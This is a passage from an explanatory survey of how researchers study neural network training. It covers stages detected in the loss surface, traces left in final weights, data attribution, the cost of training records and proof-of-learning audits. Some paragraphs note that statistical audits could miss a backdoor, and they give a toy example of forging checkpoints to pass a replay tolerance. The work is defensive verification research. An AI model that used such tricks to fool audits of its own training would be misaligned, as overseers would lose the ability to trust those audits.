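Another approach looks for stages of training in the shape of the loss surface. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the parameters can move in more ways without raising the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the trend in the estimates for transformers changed at points that coincided with known events, including the formation of particular internal structures. The coefficient can therefore help researchers identify stages without first choosing an ability to test.

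Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads with the same function had similar curves over training, while the curves of heads with different functions diverged. The method recovered events that researchers already knew about, and the curves also led them to a previously undescribed group of heads that handled common combinations of tokens.

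However, the sampling settings can affect the estimates, as they did for Pythia-1B. The definition also assumes that the model is at a local minimum, which language models have usually not reached midway through pretraining. So far, researchers have only matched changes in the coefficient to events after training, and have not used it to predict an event.

### A remnant of early training

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, such as cats. Researchers once hoped that these class-selective neurons would make networks easier to understand, because a neuron that is active only for pictures of cats would presumably be used to recognise cats.

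Biderman and colleagues describe two later studies that undermined this reading. In 2021, Leavitt and Morcos found that such selectivity harmed networks' performance, which left unclear why training would produce the neurons at all. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues explained the neurons as a remnant of early training.

Tests of the finished network could have shown that it does not need these neurons, but only its training history could explain why they are there. Researchers could make the same mistake with other easily interpreted structures, since a structure may survive after the network stops depending on it.

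### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of whether researchers understand training. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before its run ends, and ideally before it begins; intervene when a run is heading towards a bad result; and design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Passing these tests is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. For example, a developer who tries a thousand data mixtures and keeps the best one has a working design but may not know why it works.

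Researchers can predict a model's loss well, but its abilities much less well. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) calculated how long an induction head takes to form. The time grows with the square of the input's length, so the head takes about four times as long to form when the input is twice as long. They also proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. But the theory covers a minimal task and a modified transformer, so it cannot predict when an induction head will form in a commercial language model.

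*Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises a more practical forecasting method from Snell and colleagues. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The researchers measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, which let them predict from small models whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Predicting which passages a language model will memorise is harder. Biderman and others tried this with smaller models and partly trained ones, and concluded that their method was not good enough.

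The best evidence on intervening in training comes from Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained models to fill in missing words. At one point the loss dropped sharply, and attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Scores on a grammar test improved only later. Suppressing these links during training delayed that improvement, so the links contributed to the ability, at least in this kind of model. The experiment doesn't show how to rescue a run that is going wrong, because the researchers already knew which structure to suppress and which ability would follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* found no published system that monitors a large run, detects a problem and corrects it automatically.

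Filtering training data has had some success in keeping knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered in different ways to remove text related to biological hazards. The models lacked the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to restore through fine-tuning. But removing data can have side effects. In one experiment, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise what remained about others.

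In some cases that seem simple, researchers still can't give a model exactly the property they want. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each occupation in proportion to their share of its workers. Biderman and colleagues point out that matching those proportions in the training data is not enough, and they know of no training method that achieves this.

### Are these explanations fitted afterwards?

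A sceptic could object that researchers can nearly always find some internal quantity that changed before an ability appeared, because a large network has millions to choose from and the researchers already know how the run ended. The measures of grokking are open to this objection because Nanda and colleagues defined them after studying the finished network. The stages based on the local learning coefficient are also open to it.

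The objection is weaker where an explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. Olsson and colleagues' explanation implied that one-layer models with mixed keys could acquire in-context learning, and these models did. Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and a more efficient general method, and correctly predicted that a network that had learned the general method could lose it if it continued training on too little data. The order in which models learn n-gram statistics, first measured in one kind of language model, also appeared in models with very different designs.

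Research on memorisation is less clear. Biderman and others predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later studies with better methods did. Biderman and colleagues present this as good scientific practice, but improving the method after a negative result can also be a way of fitting the evidence to the theory. The later confirmations by other researchers therefore carry more weight than the original prediction.

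A fair test of a progress measure would be to choose the measure and a threshold on one training run, then use them to predict when an ability will appear in a new run, counting any false alarms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, almost all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning still comes from studying runs after they finished.

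## What can a finished model reveal about its training?

Researchers need checkpoints to study how a model's abilities formed, and users of a deployed model rarely have them. If the developer released the weights, outsiders can still search them for traces of training. But they cannot reconstruct the whole training history, because different runs can end at identical weights.

The final weight of the house-price model reveals nothing about the run that produced it, because every successful run ends at w = 300, whether it started at 0 or at 1,000. Other models retain more information because their final weights depend on where training started. For example, in the linear model with two copies of the same input, the difference between the two weights never changes during training. If the final weights are 3/4 and −1/4, they must have differed by 1 at the start, but they could have started at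 1 and 0 or at 5 and 4.

### A quantity that training preserves

The two-weight network, with output abx, has a similar trace. If gradient descent takes extremely small steps towards a slope of 1, the weights change at these rates:

da/dt = −b(ab − 1)

db/dt = −a(ab − 1)

The rate of change of a² − b² is 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt). The two terms cancel, so a² − b² stays constant.

Suppose the finished weights are (2, ½). Then a² − b² is 3.75, and it must have been 3.75 at the start. But runs from (1.94, 0) and from (3, 2.29) both end at (2, ½). The first raises the slope from 0 to 1, while the second lowers it from 6.9 to 1. Nobody could tell from the final weights which run took place, or which data it used, since any training example with equal input and output, such as (1, 1) or (5, 5), would have led to the same weights.

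In larger networks, the preserved quantities contain only a tiny part of the information in the initial weights. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. For each unit, training preserves the sum of the squared outgoing weights minus the sum of the squared incoming ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, no other independent quantity is preserved for every dataset. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and ten outputs has 50,816 weights, excluding intercepts, but only 64 preserved quantities.

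*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) connects these quantities with symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU units. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026), Tran, Bui and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer of GELU or SiLU units, two smooth alternatives to ReLU that lack this symmetry, have no preserved quantity that holds for every dataset. SwiGLU layers, common in recent language models, do have one for each hidden unit, because they multiply two groups of weights together.

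Practical training blurs even these traces, in three ways.

- **Step size:** From (1.94, 0), a run with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers a² − b² from 3.75 to 3.69, and a run with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers it to 1.88. For stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, the bound on the expected error grows with the number of steps and with the square of the learning rate. Tran and colleagues observed this pattern in language and image models.
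- **Weight decay:** In *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré showed that weight decay shrinks the preserved quantities at a predictable rate. With gradient descent, a weight decay of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, only about 0.25 per cent of a² − b² would remain.
- **The optimiser:** They also studied a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In the two-weight network, it preserves |a| − |b| instead of a² − b², so a run that ended at (2, ½) could have started at (1.5, 0) but not at (1.94, 0). In larger linear networks, they found no preserved quantity at all.

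An investigator therefore has to know a good deal about how a model was trained to learn anything more about its starting point from its weights.

### The surface around the final weights

With the training data and loss function, researchers can also calculate the gradient and curvature at the final weights to check whether training ended at a local minimum.

Curvature can also hint at the learning rate. If plain gradient descent settled at (4, ¼), where the sharpness is about 16, its learning rate must have been below 2/16, or about 0.125. If the run ended at the edge of stability, dividing 2 by the sharpness gives the learning rate itself, but only the latest one. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the rate partway through a run, the sharpness adjusted to the new rate and left no sign of the earlier one.

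This estimate does not apply to most language models, whose developers use random batches and other optimisers, and usually lower the learning rate almost to zero. Outsiders without the training data must also measure the curvature on other text, which can change the result considerably. Rescaling a ReLU network after training would distort the estimate too.

### Judging training from weight matrices

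Some researchers try to judge how well a network was trained from its weights alone. The weights of each layer form a matrix W, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer amplifies signals in different directions. In a random matrix, the eigenvalues usually fall within a limited range. Training tends to add a "heavy tail" of much larger ones, which researchers describe with a power law:

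density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

Eigenvalues twice as large are 1/4 as common when α = 2 and 1/64 as common when α = 6. According to the theory behind the method, most layers of a well-trained network have an α between 2 and 6. An α above 6 suggests too little training, and one below 2 suggests the layer has memorised its data.

In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), Martin, Peng and Mahoney applied the method to hundreds of public models. For each model, they multiplied every layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged the results. They compared this "weighted α" with the published test errors. The table gives R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight line explains, for four series of image networks.

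| Series | Models | Weighted α | Largest eigenvalue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These figures are less impressive than they look. Three of the series have six models or fewer. The models in a series also differ mainly in depth, so any number that changes steadily with depth would do well. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different designs.

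The method also ranked two language models incorrectly at first. OpenAI trained its original GPT on poorer data than GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers. Weighted α, which is supposed to be lower for better models, was nevertheless 7.01 for the original and 9.62 for GPT-2 small. Martin and colleagues, who already knew that the original was worse, then looked at α without the weighting and found many unusually high values in the original, as the theory predicts.

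Mahoney is also a co-author of a recent defence of this approach. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a related measure from statistical theory. It needs only the eigenvalues of the final layer and, apart from a constant, equals

½ log (arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

A lower value should mean a better model. The measure's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for a large collection of image networks, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the evidence from language models is weak. The measure did not work for vision transformers or for networks that use dropout just before the final layer.

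Wilson and colleagues also followed the measure during training, where it tracked the test loss much more closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. But they set one constant in these comparisons using the point in the run where the test error was lowest, which someone with only the finished weights could not do.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) make the most direct criticism in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They trained 100 networks on handwritten digits and replaced one layer at a time. Restoring the third, fourth or fifth layer to its values from before training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but often moved α far outside the "good" range. Filling a layer with new random values reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, but produced a similar spread of α. When they randomised layers in four larger pretrained models, including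 GPT-2, the average rank correlation between α and accuracy was between −0.13 and 0.01.

These replacements are a harsh test because ordinary training does not produce such networks, so a correlation among normally trained models could still hold. The test also casts more doubt on α as evidence of a model's quality than as evidence of its training history. A layer restored to its starting values is untrained, and a high α correctly indicates this even if the network still works.

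Two other results are stronger evidence against using α to infer a network's training history. A small share of untrained random layers already had an α between 2 and 6, and a network's α after training correlated with its α before training. α therefore reflects both the training and the starting weights. Good performance also doesn't require an α in the recommended range, since networks with α held at 18 to 20 throughout training did about as well as networks with α held between 2 and 6.

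The power law may be a poor description of the eigenvalues. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested it on dense layers from several image networks and accepted it for only one layer, the third dense layer of AlexNet. Within a family of similar models, an unusual α can be a reason to inspect a layer, but it is not good evidence that a particular model was trained well or badly.

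### Predicting settings and ancestry

Another approach is to train a classifier to identify a network's training settings from its weights. Researchers train thousands of networks with known settings, train the classifier on their weights, and test it on new networks.

*Classifying the classifier* (2020) tested how well training settings could be identified from 16,000 trained image networks. The method of choosing the starting weights was among the easiest settings to identify, followed by the activation function (the type of hidden unit) and the optimiser. These were generally easier to identify than the training dataset. The starting method can still be visible after training because most individual weights in a large network need not move far from their starting values.

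*MLDS* (2021) tested whether a classifier could identify which of several automata (simple abstract machines) had generated a network's training data. With five possible automata and 1,000 example networks for each, the best classifier was right 99 to 100 per cent of the time. With 100 automata, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. The choice of classifier mattered a great deal, as a decision tree was right only 3 per cent of the time with 100 automata.

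Such a classifier can only choose from the answers in its training set. If a developer used an optimiser that is not in that set, the classifier will still name one that is. Building the classifier also requires many networks similar to the one under investigation. Training them takes little compute if they are small image networks, but nobody can train 1,000 versions of a leading language model to identify the settings used for one.

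Ancestry is easier to establish, because a fine-tuned model keeps the arrangement of its parent's hidden units. Unit 17 of the fine-tuned model usually remains similar to unit 17 of its parent, whereas the same two units in independently trained networks have no particular connection. An investigator can compare two networks unit by unit, then repeat the comparison after each of 99 random shuffles of one network's units. If the networks were trained independently, there is a 1 per cent chance that the original order would match better than all 99 shuffles.

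In 2025, Zhu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on all 210 pairs of 21 language models with public weights and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The tests still worked after extensive fine-tuning. But investigators can only compare models they already have, so the tests can't identify a parent that was never released.

### Traces of data order

Language models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from early on. Lesci and colleagues showed in 2024 that memorisation in the Pythia models depended on the order of the data and the learning rate, and was stronger and lasted longer in larger models.

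In 2025, Kuditipudi and colleagues used this tendency to test whether one model was derived from another. The test applies when a developer has shuffled its training texts at random and recorded their order. An investigator measures the probability another model assigns to each text and correlates it with the text's position in the training run. An unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance, whatever the texts are about. A copy should assign slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in the run.

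They applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to text, so it can work without the weights.

The test can confirm a recorded data order, but it can't recover an unrecorded one from the model. With 100,000 texts, chance produces rank correlations of about 0.003, so a correlation of 0.02 would be overwhelming evidence of a connection. But someone who used that correlation to guess which of two texts came later would be right only about 51 per cent of the time.

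### Which examples shaped the model?

Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed. A researcher can ask how this particular model would differ if an example had been missing from its training run, or what difference the example would make on average if developers reshuffled the data and retrained. Biderman and colleagues note that papers often confuse the two questions.

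In the three-house model, we can calculate a house's effect both in a single training run and on average over possible runs. Suppose the agency starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.3 and uses each house exactly once. If the order is small, middle, large, w ends at 348. Without the middle house it would end at 397, so the middle house lowers w by 49. If the middle house comes last, it lowers w by 70. The average over all six possible orders is 60. An owner who wants to know why the agency's model gave a certain price needs the figure for the actual run, while someone deciding which houses to include in future needs the average.

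If the agency instead trains until the model converges, the order no longer matters. The model ends at 300 with the middle house and at 308 without it, so both questions have the same answer.

**Influence functions** estimate such an effect from the final weights, without retraining. Koh and Liang introduced this older statistical method to deep learning in 2017. If a model has reached a minimum, removing one of its n training examples changes the parameters by approximately

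Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the removed example and H is the Hessian of the average loss. For the middle house, the gradient is 40 and H is 7/3, so the estimate is (1/3) × (3/7) × 40, or about 5.7. The correct answer is 8. The estimate is poor because the middle house is a third of the data. It would be much better for one house among thousands.

The formula assumes that training reached a minimum that curves upward in every direction. Neural networks seldom meet this condition. Even in the two-weight network, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero at every minimum, so H⁻¹ does not exist. Researchers add a small positive number to all the eigenvalues, or replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues. But Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the formula then estimates how the model would change if the example had less weight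 and the model stayed close to its present parameters and predictions. This can differ greatly from the effect of retraining.

**Checkpoint-based methods** use copies of the model saved during training. TracIn, from 2020, compares the gradient on a training example with the gradient on the test case at several checkpoints. If the two point the same way, a training step on that example also improved the model's answer to the test case. TracIn multiplies the dot product of the two gradients at each checkpoint by the learning rate and adds up the results. This takes fairly little compute, but it doesn't account for how one step changes the effect of later ones.

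Ilyas and Engstrom's method, published in 2025, includes these later effects. It replays the training run and calculates how slightly changing the weight of each example would have altered the final model. They reported that earlier methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the true effects in large networks, while their own were close to the best possible. However, researchers need the code, the data in their original order and the random seeds to replay the run. Each behaviour they want to explain also takes at least as much computation as another training run.

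**Retraining methods** estimate an example's average effect across training runs. The obvious approach is to train many models with the example and many without it. Small effects take many runs to detect because results also vary with the seed. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the example changes it by 0.1 points, detecting the change at two standard errors would take about 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it.

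Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use the runs more efficiently. Researchers train each model on a random part of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it was trained on. Every run provides information about every example, but the method still took hundreds of thousands of runs for a collection of small photographs. TRAK, from 2023, approximates the result with far fewer models by comparing compressed gradients. For a network with 7 billion parameters, the full gradients of a million examples would fill 14 petabytes at two bytes per number. Compressed to 4,096 numbers per example, they would fit in about 8 gigabytes.

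All these methods require the training data, which developers of leading models do not release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers the simpler approach of searching the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage there, but it may instead have learned to produce those words from many other texts.

The table lists the least that an investigator needs to establish each fact about training.

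| Needed | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Some quantities preserved from the starting weights | Requires knowing the optimiser and weight decay |
| Weights alone | Signs that a layer is poorly trained | Unreliable, especially between different designs |
| Weights and comparison models | Likely settings, or a shared ancestor | Works only for settings and models already in the comparison |
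| Weights and training data | Gradient and curvature where the run ended | Says little about earlier stages |
| Weights and training data | Rough influence of individual examples | Often inaccurate for neural networks |
| Training data and method | Average effect of an example on retrained models | May not apply to the model in question |
| Training record | Exact starting weights, data order and path of the loss | Depends on what the developer saved |
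| Training record | Effect of an example on this particular run | Requires an expensive replay |

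## What must be recorded to reconstruct a training run?

A network's final weights contain little information about how it was trained, so reconstructing a run depends on what the developers saved at the time. Another team needs the data, the code and the settings to train a model of similar quality. To get the same weights, it also needs a record of the random choices, the interruptions and the order in which the computers added numbers.

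### The contents of a full record

| Stage | Item | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Code and software versions | Surface: which model and loss define it? |
| Infrastructure | Data and filtering rules | Surface: which examples shape it? |
| Infrastructure | Number and type of processors | Uniqueness: would other hardware have led elsewhere? |
| Training | Seeds and starting weights | Uniqueness: where did the run begin? |
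| Training | Exact order of the batches | Uniqueness: which of many paths did it take? |
| Training | Learning-rate schedule | Convergence: did the gradient vanish, or did the steps just become tiny? |
| Training | Checkpoints with optimiser state | Surface and convergence: how curved was the path, and were the weights still moving? |
| Training | Loss and gradient logs | Convergence: had the loss levelled off? |
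| Training | Restarts and manual changes | Uniqueness: does the written recipe alone lead to this model? |
| Testing | Every evaluation, including those of abandoned runs | Uniqueness: which other models could the developers have released? |

The number of processors matters partly because it can change the order of the data. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers trained a billion-parameter model on 8, 16, 32 and 64 graphics processors. With a standard data loader, the program that feeds examples to the processors, scores on one group of tests differed by up to 0.82 points, about four times the threshold that the tests' creators had used when comparing datasets. With Zephon, a loader that keeps the order fixed, the scores differed by 0.05 points. Zephon's developers ran the experiment, but it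 shows how a team comparing two datasets on different numbers of processors could mistake an effect of the hardware for one of the data.

Reconstructing a training run requires the loss on a fixed test set as well as the training loss, because the training loss also depends on the mix of text in the batches. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and an unusually complete training record. Between 150 and 250 billion tokens, the model's average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 because the mix of text varied, while its loss on a fixed set of held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. Someone who had only the training loss might have concluded that the run was going wrong. Logs of the weights also show that the matrix that turns tokens into numbers almost stopped changing after about 250 billion tokens, while some matrices in the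 attention layers kept growing until the end.

Evaluation results can show why developers changed their code. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, retrained OLMo 3 7B on Google's chips. At one point the new run seemed to outperform the original, but held-out tests revealed that a bug in the data loader had let the model memorise text. A record of only the final scores would leave out this episode.

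Test scores can also be hard to reproduce exactly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a team would need to record, including the exact prompts, the software versions and the other requests in the same batch.

### The cost of checkpoints

Researchers can study a model partway through training with only its weights at that point, but to resume training they also need the optimiser's state. Two runs with identical weights can diverge at the next step if their optimiser states differ. Suppose the house-price model has reached w = 290, the gradient is −23 and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves w to 292.3. A common form of momentum adds nine tenths of a running total of past gradients to the current gradient. If that total is −100, w moves to 301.3 instead.

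The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter, and a resumable checkpoint must store these along with the weights. At four bytes per number, that is 12 bytes per parameter, or about 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. A thousand checkpoints take 84 terabytes. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that is about 1,700 dollars a month, a small sum for anyone who can afford to train such a model.

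Saving a checkpoint at every one of the 1.41 million steps in OLMo 3 7B's first training stage would take 118 petabytes and cost about 2.4 million dollars a month. Saving one every thousand steps reduces this to 118 terabytes. To examine a particular step, a researcher can load the checkpoint before it and replay at most 999 steps, less than 0.1 per cent of the run. Examining every step would still require replaying the whole run.

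Developers can also space checkpoints unevenly. Pythia's checkpoints come from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then from every thousandth step, which suits a model that changes fastest at the start.

The rest of the record takes less space. Three numbers per step, such as the loss, the gradient's size and the learning rate, would fill only 17 megabytes for the first stage of OLMo 3 7B. The 5.93 trillion training tokens in that stage would fill about 24 terabytes at four bytes each. The batch order needs almost no space if a program can recompute it from the seed and a list of files.

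### What exact replay requires

If a replay does not follow the original path exactly, it may drift towards a different model. Most machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to replay a step of their cluster's work, bit for bit, on a different kind of computer. This required strict rules for five things:

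- **Sums:** Every computer adds numbers in the same order, including when the cluster combines gradients from different processors.
- **Multiplying and adding:** Some hardware rounds after each operation, and some only once at the end. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 is 0 if the computer rounds the product first, but 0.0029 if it does not. All computers must use the same method.
- **Tiny numbers:** Apple's graphics processors replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so the other hardware has to do the same.
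- **Random numbers:** Different processors generate different numbers from the same seed. The software therefore calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.
- **Data order:** The sequence of text depends on the seed and the list of files, whatever the number of processors.

These rules slowed training. On six machines with eight processors each, OPEN-1B's software was about five times slower than ordinary software. On one machine, with both programs using the same 16-bit number format, it was 12 times slower. Partly because of this slowdown, the team trained on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averages 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

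Exact replay requires less extra computation when the hardware stays the same. In the small fine-tuning runs of *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), deterministic mode did not slow training. But training diverged from the ordinary mode within the first few steps, so deterministic mode cannot retrace a run that used the ordinary mode. Developers have to switch it on before a run starts. At a larger scale, Google's retraining of OLMo 3 repeated 127 steps after a machine failed, and the logged loss was identical each time.

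Many researchers do not attempt exact replay. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) records the versions of 129 software packages and a hash of the data, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. It compares three seeds for each design and looks for consistent effects.

Comparing runs exactly also helps developers find faults in their own systems. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a tool that compares two runs bit by bit and finds the first operation at which they differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than 20 problems in production training, including data corruption that existing checks had missed. The tool cut debugging time from days to minutes.

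### Proving that a run produced a model

A developer could publish a false record, for example to hide a dataset. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating the whole run to check the record would take as much computation as the original. Hardware noise would also make even a faithful replay drift away from the recorded weights.

Jia and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier replays the training for some of the intervals between checkpoints and accepts a result if it lies within a distance δ of the next checkpoint. δ allows for hardware noise, and one suggestion is to set it to the average size of a few training updates.

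The tolerance also makes fraud possible. Suppose the estate agency wants to sell a model with w = 360 and claim that it came from the three sales. It trains honestly to w = 300, then invents 12 more checkpoints, each 5 higher than the last, and reports a learning rate of 0.01 for them. A verifier who replays the last step from 355 gets 353.7. That differs from the claimed 360 by 6.3, so a verifier with a tolerance of 10 accepts the step. The other 11 false steps also pass, although gradient descent would never have moved w away from 300.

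Researchers have since found ways to produce false proofs for neural networks with little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that fixing some of these weaknesses will require a better understanding of optimisation.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to verify a developer's claims about training data. Language models retain recent text best, so a verifier can take the data that the developer claims to have used just before each checkpoint and test whether the checkpoint fits it unusually well. Donaghy and colleagues object that such statistical checks could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, because a developer can create one with a few training examples.

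Bit-exact replay removes the need for a tolerance. OPEN-1B's developers published a hash for each step, covering the data, weights, gradients and optimiser state, so a verifier can detect any difference. But at the speed measured on one machine, a single H100 processor would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and 2.4 years to check the entire run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different parts. If only one of the 80,957 steps were false, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The library that performs the exact arithmetic is proprietary, which makes the verification software itself harder to check.

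*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning that a customer outsources. The contractor seals the records before a public source of random numbers selects the parts to check, so the contractor cannot predict which parts will be checked. The replay matched all 2,100 tested steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a separate demonstration with 20 units of training, the random draw of three units included the one that contained a fabricated update, and the audit rejected the run. This shows that the audit can detect a fabricated update in a unit it checks, but a draw of three would include that unit only 15 per cent of the time.

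Developers who want to keep their data and weights secret could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes Kaizen, a system that can prove that a developer trained a particular network by gradient descent on a particular dataset. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, recent policy analyses describe such proofs as promising but currently impractical for the largest models.

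Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the developer submits. A company could train ten models, choose the one whose behaviour suits it best and honestly prove how it trained that one. To detect this, an outsider would need evidence of the other nine runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests getting such evidence by logging snapshots of the weights in data centres during every large run, which the developer would later have to explain.

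### Public training records

Four open projects show how much developers can release. The table gives the amount of pretraining text for each model, but the OLMo 3 figure covers only the first stage.

| Project | Models | Text per model | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 16, up to 12 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 154 per model |
| LLM360's Amber (2023) | One, 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 360 |
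| OLMo 3 7B (2025) | One, 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | At intervals during training |
| OPEN-1B (2026) | One, 1.6 billion | 400 billion | About 810, one every 100 steps |

All four projects released their training data. Pythia's developers trained its models on text in the same order, so researchers can compare model sizes without data order affecting the result. Ai2 also released OLMo 3's code, settings, logs and evaluations. Only OPEN-1B's developers designed their run to be replayed exactly on different kinds of hardware.

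A good record can let another team reproduce a model's training loss without replaying the run exactly. Amirkhanyan and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 7B from Ai2's initial weights using different software and chips, and the loss followed Ai2's published curve through the whole first stage. They also started a run from new random weights, and its loss stayed close to the curve for the 50,000 steps they trained it. A retrained model with a similar loss may still give different individual answers from the original.

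### Browsing checkpoints with LensLapse

Reading a public training record usually requires programming. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a free web application in which users move a slider through a model's checkpoints. It uses the logit lens, which converts the model's internal values after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. A grid shows the most likely token at every layer and position, and a graph shows how the probability of a chosen token changes over training.

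One example uses a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At step 16, the model's predictions are almost uniform. "Tokyo" first becomes the most likely answer at step 8,000, but other answers overtake it for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. By the end of training, at step 143,000, "Tokyo" is the most likely answer again, with a probability of 8.2 per cent. A researcher who had only the checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 143,000 could easily conclude that it had been the most likely answer throughout.

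Okada and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens can be unreliable for the middle layers, so a token in the display's grid may not reflect what the model computes there. Compressing checkpoints can also distort the display. When the researchers converted the final checkpoint to an 8-bit format, its top predictions matched the original's in only 52 or 71 per cent of cases, depending on the method. With a 16-bit format, all of them matched.

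### From open models to closed ones

LensLapse also shows why small models are an imperfect guide to larger ones. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters learned to rank "Paris" first as the location of the Eiffel Tower at step 32,000, though it later fell to third. The models with 14 million and 70 million parameters never ranked "Paris" first at any checkpoint shown, so their histories don't show this change.

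The gap between open suites and leading commercial models is much wider. Even Pythia's largest model trained on only about a twentieth as much text as OLMo 3 7B did in its first stage. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a behaviour in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data, and that success at one scale is a limited guide to success at the next. They also report that a model's early checkpoints are better predictors of what it will finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. A company's private checkpoints would therefore be more useful for predicting what its model will memorise than a public suite of small models.

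Pythia and OPEN-1B also cover only pretraining, so their checkpoints cannot show how reinforcement learning changes a chatbot. And most suites contain only one run per model. PolyPythias has ten runs at each size, but only for small models.

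## Is the training of neural networks opaque, and does it matter?

Researchers with a complete record of a training run can replay it exactly, but philosophers disagree about whether the researchers would then understand it. Drawing a few distinctions settles the part of the dispute that is about words.

### The rule, the code and the run

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argue that the training procedure is transparent but the trained network is not. Their example is the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Appel and Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 cases the way a mathematician would. Suppose a mathematician instead trains a network to recognise cases that need no more than four colours, and it makes no mistakes in testing. The mathematician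 knows how the training worked, but not what rule the network applies to the 1,834 cases, so the network's answers are evidence for the theorem rather than a proof. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), an earlier paper by Duede, explains that the trained network is opaque because it develops its algorithm by itself during training.

Duede and Davey take their terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program, each of which can exist without the others:

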